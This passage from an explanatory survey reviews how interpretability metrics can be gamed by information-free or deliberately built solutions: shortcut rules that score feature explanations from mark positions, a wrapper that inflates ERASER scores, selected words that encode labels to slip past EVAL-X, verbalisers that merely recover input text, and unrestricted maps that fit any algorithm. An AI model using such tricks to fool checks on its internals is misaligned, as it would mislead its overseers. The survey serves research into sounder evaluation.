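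The experiment also doesn't show that SAEs in general cannot find the true features. In the revised paper, three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in the more realistic case, but the fourth, TopK, did well. Heap and colleagues had also found that standard SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly in artificial data, given enough dictionary entries and the right penalty. Their data had only twice as many features as dimensions, with about five active at once. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions because SAEs for language models are usually that large or larger.

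Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark in which features are correlated, as they probably are in real networks. They measured recovery as the average similarity between each true feature and its closest match in the dictionary. Explained variance was almost the same for a TopK SAE with a limit of 20 active features (0.897) and a BatchTopK SAE with a limit of 100 (0.891), but recovery was 0.644 for the first and only 0.489 for the second. TopK did not stand out on Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one. Because Gemma's true features are unknown, the researchers can't tell whether TopK found more of them and the scores didn't reflect this, or whether it lost its advantage on real activations.

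The first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, presented the 9% recovery rate as proof that SAEs "fail at their core task" and suggested that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a network's internal mechanisms. The revised abstract, listed by the machine learning conference ICML, mentions that one of the four designs was an exception and concludes that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The frozen baselines support this conclusion better than the original one, because a score that random parts can nearly reach does not show whether the trained SAE found real features. Both abstracts say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, although the revised paper advises researchers to read the gap on each metric separately instead of looking for a single verdict.

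## Can an explanation earn a high score without being read?

In the tests with random networks and random SAE parts, the language model doing the scoring still had a written description of each feature. A more direct test is to remove the description. If the score stays high without it, a high score can't show that the description is good.

The degenerate solution in this test is an information-free rule, which lacks the information the score is supposed to depend on. A simple example is the detector that outputs "honest" without using the transcript. Researchers have recently tried such rules on written explanations of neurons and features, and on systems that describe a network's activations in words.

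### How researchers score a written explanation

To explain a feature, researchers usually collect passages on which it fires and ask a language model to sum up what they have in common, for instance "units of measurement". Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, describe three common tasks for the scorer, the language model that tests this description on other passages:

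- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token.
- In detection, it predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description.

The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions and the truth,

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²],

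where aᵢ is the feature's true activation on token i, pᵢ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The sums run over the tokens of all the passages together. Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, so researchers can score them by balanced accuracy. They need examples on which the right answer is "no", and for fuzzing these passages need marks too, although the feature doesn't fire on any of their tokens. The software that prepares the examples has to put the marks somewhere.

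### A rule that looks only at the marks

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the placement of the marks can reveal the answer. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their descriptions and scores. Chen drew 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small and examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 20 passages on which the feature fires (positives) and 5 on which it doesn't (negatives).

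Neuronpedia cut these passages to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of the positives the peak falls on the ninth token, at the centre. The software then marks every token with at least 0.3 times the peak activation, which nearly always includes the central one. In the negatives, it picks the positions to mark with a random number generator, restarted from the same seed each time. The marks therefore fall on the same positions in all of a feature's negatives, and almost never on the centre.

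Chen's rule outputs "yes" if the centre token is marked and "no" otherwise. It uses neither the description nor the words of the passage, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

A second rule only counts the marks in each example and answers "yes" whenever the count differs from the negatives' count. Its balanced accuracy is 0.969. This works because the software gives each negative as many marks as the positives have active tokens on average, rounded up, but in the positives it marks only the strongly active tokens. Positives therefore have 1.9 marks on average, and negatives have 3.6.

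The table compares these rules on three sets of examples. Delphi is open-source software for this kind of scoring. Its current version always marks one particular position in the negative examples, so the position rule for Delphi answers "yes" when that position has no mark.

| Examples | Position rule | Mark-count rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
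| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with delphi, 50 features | 0.978 | 0.944 | not run |

The Gemma passages have 127 tokens and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre no longer reveals the answer. The number of marks still does.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked for the scorers, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. An error in this reconstruction would matter most for the centre rule. If the marks in the negatives had fallen at random, 3.6 marks on 17 tokens would hit the centre about 21% of the time, and the rule could score at most about 0.89. Chen calculates 0.880 for this case. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would win on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The mark-count rule is less affected because it doesn't depend on where the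 marks fall.

### How much the marks can give away

Chen also gives a formula for the best score that any rule can reach from the marks alone. Suppose the number of marks varies as follows in an invented set of examples:

| Marks | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| 4 | 0% | 60% | 60 points |

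The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is half the sum of the differences, here (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. For any rule that uses only the number of marks, the balanced accuracy (BA) satisfies

BA ≤ ½(1 + TV),

which is 0.85 in this example. The best rule answers "yes" to every count that is more common among the positives, so to one or two marks. It is right about 80% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, and the average is 0.85. No other rule can do better, because a "yes" to three or four marks would lose more on the negatives than it gained on the positives.

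The bound also gives a minimum for the average TV. The mark-count rule reaches 0.969 on the GPT-2 runs, so the average TV there must be at least 2 × 0.969 − 1, or about 0.94, which means the positives and negatives hardly overlap in their number of marks.

If positive and negative examples had the same distribution of marks, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score 0.5. Chen suggests doing this by giving each negative the marks of a randomly chosen positive for the same feature, but has not built such a dataset.

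### Did the language models use the shortcut?

Chen's evidence doesn't show that the language models followed the centre rule. A model that did would have scored about as well as the rule, and the language models scored much lower. The most informative examples are those the rule gets wrong. Chen checked 50 features for these and found only 16 for each of three language models. Eleven were positives without a mark in the centre, of which the models accepted 9, 9 and 10. The other five were negatives with a mark in the centre, and the models rejected them all. These numbers are small, but they give no sign that the models relied on the centre.

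It is less clear whether the language models used the mark count. They tended to be more accurate on features where the mark-count rule was also more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have used the count, or some features may fire so sharply that both the rule and the models are accurate on them.

A scorer trained on such examples can learn to make predictions without using the explanation. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens a feature fires on. With descriptions, its average correlation on new features was 0.526. The same network trained without descriptions reached 0.438, though the position of the peak may not explain all of that score, because the network could also use the words of the passage. But when Chen tested the network trained with descriptions on passages cut at random places, its score fell to 0.193.

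Random cuts also make it possible to check whether a scorer can use a description. On 49 features, a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among features. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Jev ranked the features in a similar order on the original passages, so Chen found no evidence that the shortcut makes published rankings wrong. However, 49 features and one scorer are a weak test of that.

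### A rule that uses the order of the passages

Simulation scores have a different weakness. In 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions and simulations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The passages for each neuron include random ones and those on which it fires most strongly. OpenAI's files list the top five first, so Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest. Over 400 neurons, the rule's average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

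Chen thought of this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 can't have used the same trick because it didn't know the order of the passages. But the rule beats GPT-4 even though it treats all the tokens in a passage alike, so a simulator can get a respectable correlation by recognising which passages are relevant, without knowing which words in them the neuron responds to. The best possible predictor of this kind gives every token its passage's true average activation and scores 0.288.

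Using a description to recognise the relevant passages is legitimate, but it is a weaker achievement than most people would infer from a score for predicting individual tokens. Chen recommends also reporting the correlation within passages, which measures how well the predictions distinguish between tokens in the same passage. GPT-4's correlation within passages was 0.143, so it could do this to some extent.

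### Other reasons to be careful with fuzzing

Fuzzing scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues reworded explanations without changing their meaning and scored them again. They measured reliability as the share of score variation due to lasting differences between features. On the two language models tested, reliability was 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation and 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. This instability is a separate problem from Chen's shortcut, because a scorer that used only the marks would give the same answers whatever the wording.

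Simulation's reliability fell to about zero when van der Ben and colleagues kept the method the same but drew new example passages. Overall, choices such as the passages and the model that writes the descriptions affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. A small difference in score between SAEs from two different papers may therefore not reflect any difference between the SAEs themselves.

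Paulo and Belrose avoid explanations. They show a person or a language model five passages, four on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. People were right 64% of the time on 105 features, compared with 20% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The odd passage has random tokens marked, about as many as the others have on average, which guards against the simplest way of finding it by counting marks.

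This task is meant to measure whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, so doing well on it without an explanation is not a fault, though it would be one in a metric for how accurate a description is.

### Damaging a correct explanation

A useful metric's score should change not only when the explanation is removed, but also when it is only partly wrong, for example too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires on pets. Given six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

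- Recall is the share of the pictures on which the neuron fires that fit the explanation. It is 100% for "pet" but also for "animal".
- Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the explanation on which the neuron fires. It is 100% for "pet" but also for "cat".
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that fit the explanation and make the neuron fire by the number that do at least one of the two. It is 1 for "pet", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", so it is the only one of the three that singles out the right answer.

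Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two general tests. They represent a correct explanation as a list of labels, one for each input: 1 if the explanation fits the input and 0 if it doesn't. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half, which makes the explanation too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which makes it too broad. A good metric should give a lower score after either change.

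Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs and the correct explanation fits exactly those 10. The missing-labels test leaves about 5 correct labels, and the extra-labels test adds about 10 wrong ones. The scores are then as follows:

| Metric | Correct labels | Half of them missing | Ten extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
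| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy barely changes when half of an explanation's 20 positive labels are wrong, because it measures the 10 false positives against the 9,990 inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire, an error rate of about 0.1%.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. They required the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every test. The results were:

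- Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).
- Recall, balanced accuracy and AUROC failed the extra-labels test, so they favour explanations that are too broad.
- Precision failed the missing-labels test, and so did the difference between the neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the explanation and on those that don't. The versions of balanced accuracy and AUROC that swap the roles of neuron and explanation failed it too. These metrics favour explanations that are too narrow.
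- Plain accuracy and Spearman rank correlation failed both tests.
- Correlation failed the extra-labels test when the inputs were a mixture of top-activating and random ones, and Spearman correlation on such a mixture failed as well.
- The results for two other metrics were inconclusive.

Most of the failures come from rare features. When a neuron fired on more than 10% of the inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test. SAE features usually fire much less often than that.

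The failure of correlation on mixed samples directly affects OpenAI's simulation scores. Suppose a neuron fires on 0.2% of passages and a broad description wrongly covers another 0.2%. A sample of 25 random passages will include a wrongly covered one only about 5% of the time. Otherwise, the broad description gets the same score as the correct one. Detection with random negatives has the same problem. If a feature fires on dogs, the description "animals" loses points only when the negatives include another animal.

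Oikarinen and colleagues also checked the metrics on neurons whose meaning they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Correlation on mixed samples scored only 0.66. Precision and balanced accuracy both scored 0.80 despite failing one of the tests, so a metric that fails a test can still be useful for choosing among very different explanations.

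These tests also can't detect a scorer that gets its labels from a shortcut, because they take the labels as given and check only the formula that compares them with the neuron's activity. Correlation passes both tests, but Chen got an average correlation of 0.73 on Neuronpedia's cropped passages by predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for every other token.

### Describing activations without access to them

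Some newer methods give a language model the activations of another model and ask it to describe them or answer questions about them, rather than explaining one feature at a time. This is called activation verbalisation. The model that answers is the verbaliser, and the model under study is the target. Researchers hope to learn something that the target's input text doesn't already reveal.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing evaluations require the activations at all. It examines two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary language model while the model processes a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about activations. The evaluation covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. For example, the target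 processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to answer "dollar".

The information-free baseline was the same language model, given the input text and the question but not the activations. The table shows the share of correct answers when both target and verbaliser were Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
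| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With Ministral, another model of similar size, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. So a high score on these tasks is not evidence that a verbaliser has extracted any information about the target beyond its input.

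LIT must still use the activations, because it isn't given the input text and has to get at least the name of the country from them. But once it has the name, it can supply the currency from its own knowledge. To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at one layer, and then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This method averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer, although LIT did better on the two questions about athletes.

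### Facts that only the target knows

A better evaluation needs questions that the verbaliser can't answer from the text and its own knowledge. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented people with six attributes each, including country, favourite food and favourite sport. They trained the target, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of these people. In the original version, the attributes fit stereotypes about the names. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the attributes at random, and PersonaQA-Fantasy uses made-up names and attributes.

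LIT named the right country for 72% of people in the original version, 3% in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version. The text-only baseline scored 36%, 2% and 0%. LIT's success on the original therefore seems to come largely from guessing a country that suits the name. Even when the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones.

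Patchscopes did better on some shuffled attributes, scoring 27% on board games and 24% on sports. But it produces one answer for each layer of the verbaliser, and the evaluation counts it as correct if any of those answers is right. Li and colleagues attribute these scores to lucky guesses among the few possible games and sports.

They also tested the reverse case, in which the verbaliser had learned the fantasy facts and the target had not. The target is then a null model because it lacks the knowledge in question, so a faithful verbaliser should fail. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT was right 27% of the time and Patchscopes 37%. When both models had learned such facts, the averages were 24% and 35%, so the scores were no higher when the target had the knowledge. Guessing may account for part of these scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in the experiment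 where both models had learned the facts.

The scores of zero on PersonaQA-Fantasy are harder to interpret, because a fact stored in the target's weights may not appear in its activations when it processes a prompt that only mentions a name. If it doesn't, even a perfect verbaliser would fail. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) raised this point in response to an earlier version of the paper, noting that the best known linear probe on a related dataset was only 25% accurate.

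Karvonen and colleagues also trained their own verbalisers, called activation oracles, on about a million varied examples and tested them on a rebuilt version of the shuffled data. For open models, this training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the amount of training made no clear difference. The input contained only a person's name, so the oracles must have read some, but not many, of the facts from the activations.

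### Follow-ups in 2026

An oracle can appear to report the target's internal state when it is only recovering the nearby text and answering from that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this text inversion. To rule it out, they found 54 short phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the target wrote both when a problem was complete and when it lacked necessary information. The target's state should have differed between the two contexts even though the words were the same. The oracle classified both contexts the same way for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

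They also tested the oracle without activations. The questions covered topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, on which the Chinese model Qwen3 withholds information. The oracle was itself a version of Qwen3, and it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training had apparently weakened its censorship, so its answers were not evidence of what information the target was withholding.

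Jakkli and colleagues did find one case that text inversion can't explain. They pushed the target's activations in a direction associated with pirates, so slightly that a language model reading the output detected no change, but the oracle detected the push.

Low scores can also be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some oracles answer "no" to almost everything. On one test for sycophancy, where a model adapts its answer to please the user, an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. It usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was right, but not high enough to change its answer. The paper attributes much of the earlier near-chance performance to this bias toward "no". The bias can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUROC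 of only 0.60 on their own sycophancy test.

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a verbaliser that needs no labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Descriptions score higher when the reconstruction is more accurate, and their systems recover 60 to 80% of the variance. They warn that the descriptions often fit the general theme but contain false details.

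Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstruction score reflects such details. For one publicly released model, the description of an activation gave a better reconstruction than a description from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when another language model made a single claim in the description false, the original gave the better reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, this difference is barely distinguishable from chance. The comparison also assumes that the original descriptions were true, and some may not have been. Even so, a good reconstruction is weak evidence for any particular sentence in a description.

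Some researchers are trying to separate information in the activations from information the verbaliser already had. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the verbaliser describes the activations in writing before it receives any question, and a second model answers from that text. People can inspect the text, but it could still include the verbaliser's own guesses.

Another approach is to keep the text the same and change the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three such versions of one model processed the same text, a single verbaliser gave three different answers. Recovering the text can't explain the differences, because the text was the same each time. This is good evidence that verbalisers can pick up something specific to the target,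 at least when training has given the target one narrow secret. Karvonen and colleagues caution that results from such narrow cases may not carry over to ordinary training, which changes a model in many ways at once.

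## Can a deliberately wrong account of a network reach a perfect score?

Most of the degenerate solutions so far, such as the random networks used to test saliency maps, were not designed to score well. A solution designed to exploit a particular metric is a harder test. Researchers have built such solutions for metrics that score highlighted words and for one that scores accounts of a network's algorithm, and some reached the maximum score. These metrics test an explanation by giving a network unusual inputs or putting it into unusual internal states. The solutions exploit the metric only in those unusual cases and leave the network's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

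### Scoring highlighted words

One way to explain a text classifier's decision is to highlight the words that mattered most. ERASER, a benchmark for such explanations, deletes words and measures how the classifier's confidence changes. Let x be the full text, e the highlighted words and x∖e the remaining words. Let ŷ be the class that the classifier predicts for the full text, and p(ŷ | x) the probability it gives that class. Then

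comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖e),

sufficiency = p(ŷ | e) − p(ŷ | x).

Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier loses confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is high if it stays confident when given only those words. (ERASER gives sufficiency the opposite sign, so lower is better there.) Adding the two scores cancels p(ŷ | x) and leaves p(ŷ | e) − p(ŷ | x∖e), which can't exceed 1.

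Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised these scores while keeping the classifier's predictions and the highlighted words the same on ordinary text. Their explanations highlighted a tenth of the words, and neither that tenth nor the remainder reads like a normal document. They trained a second network to recognise which kind of input it was looking at, and put a wrapper around the classifier that acted on the result:

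- If the input is a full text, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier.
- If the input consists of the highlighted words for some class, the wrapper gives that class a probability of 1.
- If the input is what remains after someone has removed the highlighted words for some class, the wrapper gives that class a probability of 0.

Suppose a classifier is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The wrapper lowers the second confidence to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible value for that review.

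The table shows the sum of the two scores on film reviews (Movies) and on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). Attention highlights the words the network weights most internally, and LIME estimates each word's importance by removing words and observing the output.

| Highlighting method | Movies | Movies, wrapped | BoolQ | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
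| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

On average, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness by 0.59 on Movies and 0.63 on BoolQ, and sufficiency by 0.05 on Movies and 0.20 on BoolQ. Sufficiency had less room to rise because the highlighted words alone already made the classifier confident. The wrapped scores are below 1 mainly because the second network sometimes misjudged the kind of input.

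Randomly chosen words are the clearest degenerate solution, since choosing them doesn't involve the classifier at all. With the wrapper, they beat every unwrapped method on both datasets. The paper gives identical figures for random words on the two datasets, which suggests a copying error, but the other methods show similar gains from the wrapper.

The wrapper changes the classifier, so it can't affect comparisons of highlighting methods on one fixed classifier. It matters when a benchmark ranks whole systems, each with its own classifier and explanations, because a system can then move up the ranking based on how it treats fragments of text that no user would enter.

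### Hiding the answer in the explanation

Some systems first select a few words as an explanation and then classify the text from those words alone. If one network learns both steps, the selected words can become a code for the classification. The first step might select a full stop for reviews it classifies as positive and a comma for those it classifies as negative. The second step would then recover the classification perfectly, but the explanation would contain no evidence for it.

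EVAL-X is a test meant to catch such codes. It trains a separate network, the evaluator, to predict the true label from texts with randomly chosen words hidden. The evaluator then classifies each text from the selected words alone. It has never learned that a comma means "negative", so its accuracy should drop sharply if the explanation is a code.

Hsia and colleagues defeated this test by encoding the classifier's prediction in words that the evaluator already understands. For every word in the training data, they computed how many times more often it appears under one label than under the other. From each new review, they selected the words with the highest ratio for the label the classifier predicted. The procedure uses no other information about the classifier.

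They counted a code as caught if the evaluator's accuracy fell more than 10% below the classifier's, which was 92.5% on Movies. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one selected word and 77.6% with five, so EVAL-X caught both codes. With ten words it was 83.7%, so the code narrowly escaped, and with 100 it was 92.4%. Someone who has access to the evaluator can do better by searching each review for a single word that makes the evaluator output the desired label. Hsia and colleagues point out that the evaluator's accuracy would then equal the classifier's exactly.

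Whether the selected words are a bad explanation depends on the target property. Words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, so they may help to justify the label. But they don't show anything about how the classifier reached the label, because a classifier that worked completely differently and made the same predictions would get the same explanations.

### Swapping part of a computation

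Deleting words tests which inputs matter. To learn how a network computes its answer, researchers often propose an algorithm and test whether the network follows it. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to follow an algorithm. Roughly, each intermediate value in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must have the same effect as changing the value.

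The usual test is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces some of its activations with those from another input, the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compares the outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

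In an example task, the input is four symbols, and the answer is "yes" if the symbols match within both the left and right pairs, or within neither. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results. For the base input AABC, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source input DEFF, the left pair doesn't match. If the algorithm runs on the base but uses the left result from the source, both results are "mismatched" and the output becomes "yes". A network that follows this algorithm should also switch to "yes" when the researcher replaces the activations that hold the left result with those from the source.

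Another circuit, adapted from an example in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, has two internal values. One records whether the left pair matches, but nothing later in the circuit uses it. The other is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four symbols in one step and copies to the output. Swapping the left value therefore leaves the output at "no", and the swap counts as a failure. If each pair matches half the time, independently of the others, IIA is 50%, the same as guessing.

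But networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers may re-describe the activations before swapping. An alignment map φ turns the activations h into an equally long list of new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In the circuit above, let 1 stand for "matched" and "yes" and 0 for "mismatched" and "no". Suppose φ keeps the left value as the first coordinate and sets the second to 1 if the left value equals the final answer and 0 if it doesn't.

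For the base, the left value is 1 and the answer is 0, so the coordinates are (1, 0). Taking the first coordinate from the source gives (0, 0). Converting this back gives a left value of 0 and an answer that differs from it, which is 1. The circuit copies this answer to the output, which is now "yes", as the algorithm requires. The output matches the algorithm for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. The map compares two separate results whenever it converts the coordinates back, but the circuit never compares them.

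### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this works in general. If there is no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted off in a list, even an infinite one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
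- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's values a place, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Different inputs produce different activations, so the map can give each input its own serial number and write a version of that number into every coordinate. Whichever coordinate is supposed to hold "the left pair matches" therefore contains that fact, along with everything else about the input.

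After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. If this combination never arises from an ordinary input, φ⁻¹ can send it to any setting of the activations. The serial numbers identify both inputs, and therefore determine what the algorithm would output. By the third assumption, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network produce that output, so φ⁻¹ sends the combination to that setting. Small changes to those activations leave the output the same, so there are enough suitable settings to give each combination its own, which keeps φ⁻¹ invertible.

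The map therefore acts as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to output them. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Perfect scores in practice

To see whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the linear map rotates or reflects the space of activations. The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network whose computation can be reversed exactly. They trained the linear and non-linear maps to make the swaps succeed and measured IIA on inputs held out from training.

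The first task was hierarchical equality, the comparison of two pairs described above, but with lists of four numbers instead of symbols. On a small trained network, the linear map's score fell in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With a RevNet in place of the linear map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex RevNet reached an IIA of over 80%.

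The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%, although none could do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect scores from the start of training.

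The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these random networks. They are experimental evidence that IIA can be high even when there is no learned algorithm to find.

A third task tests a wrong account most directly. Let a, b and c each record whether a pair of number lists matches. The answer is "yes" if a and b are both true or b and c are both true. One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c" and checks whether either is true. Another computes b and "a or c" and checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values.

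Sutter and colleagues trained a network so that its second layer held the intermediate values of the first algorithm. With a linear map at that layer, IIA was essentially perfect for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second. With a RevNet, the two scores were almost equal. They then trained a network on the second algorithm, so they knew that the first was the wrong account of it. The first algorithm scored about 65% with the linear map, but both algorithms scored perfectly with the RevNet.

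They also tried an algorithm for hierarchical equality that was harder to fit. It copies the first list of numbers and does everything else in a single step. IIA stayed around 50% with all three maps, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. A RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not the full set of 1.28 million. Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show that such maps are strikingly hard to find. That is true for this algorithm, but RevNets readily fitted several others.

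### Three replies

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces, meaning along particular directions or combinations of directions. The results offer some support for this restriction. Linear maps separated the right algorithm from the wrong one in the third task, and in the largest Pythia model their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. (Allowing only the identity map would assume more, namely that each piece of information has its own neurons.)

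However, a linear map can miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. They knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

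Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. This assumes that a network stores what it uses in a form that is fairly simple to extract. In the largest Pythia model, RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect scores as training went on, whereas the random model needed more complex ones. But there is no agreed way to trade accuracy against simplicity. Researchers had the same problem with overly flexible probes and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear.

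Geiger and colleagues propose to judge an account by how well it generalises. They connect the theorem to an older philosophical argument, by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements any computation. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, because the map gives a way to control the network's output. But they deny that every such implementation explains what the network does, since an account explains little if it can't be used to predict behaviour on new kinds of input. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, we should expect the child to cope with pairs of arrows too, provided the child can tell "up" from "down".

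This reply relies on the assumption that the network processes new inputs with the same internal variables as the old ones, so that an account based on those variables will also apply to the new inputs. It doesn't depend on any general assumption about the geometry of representations.

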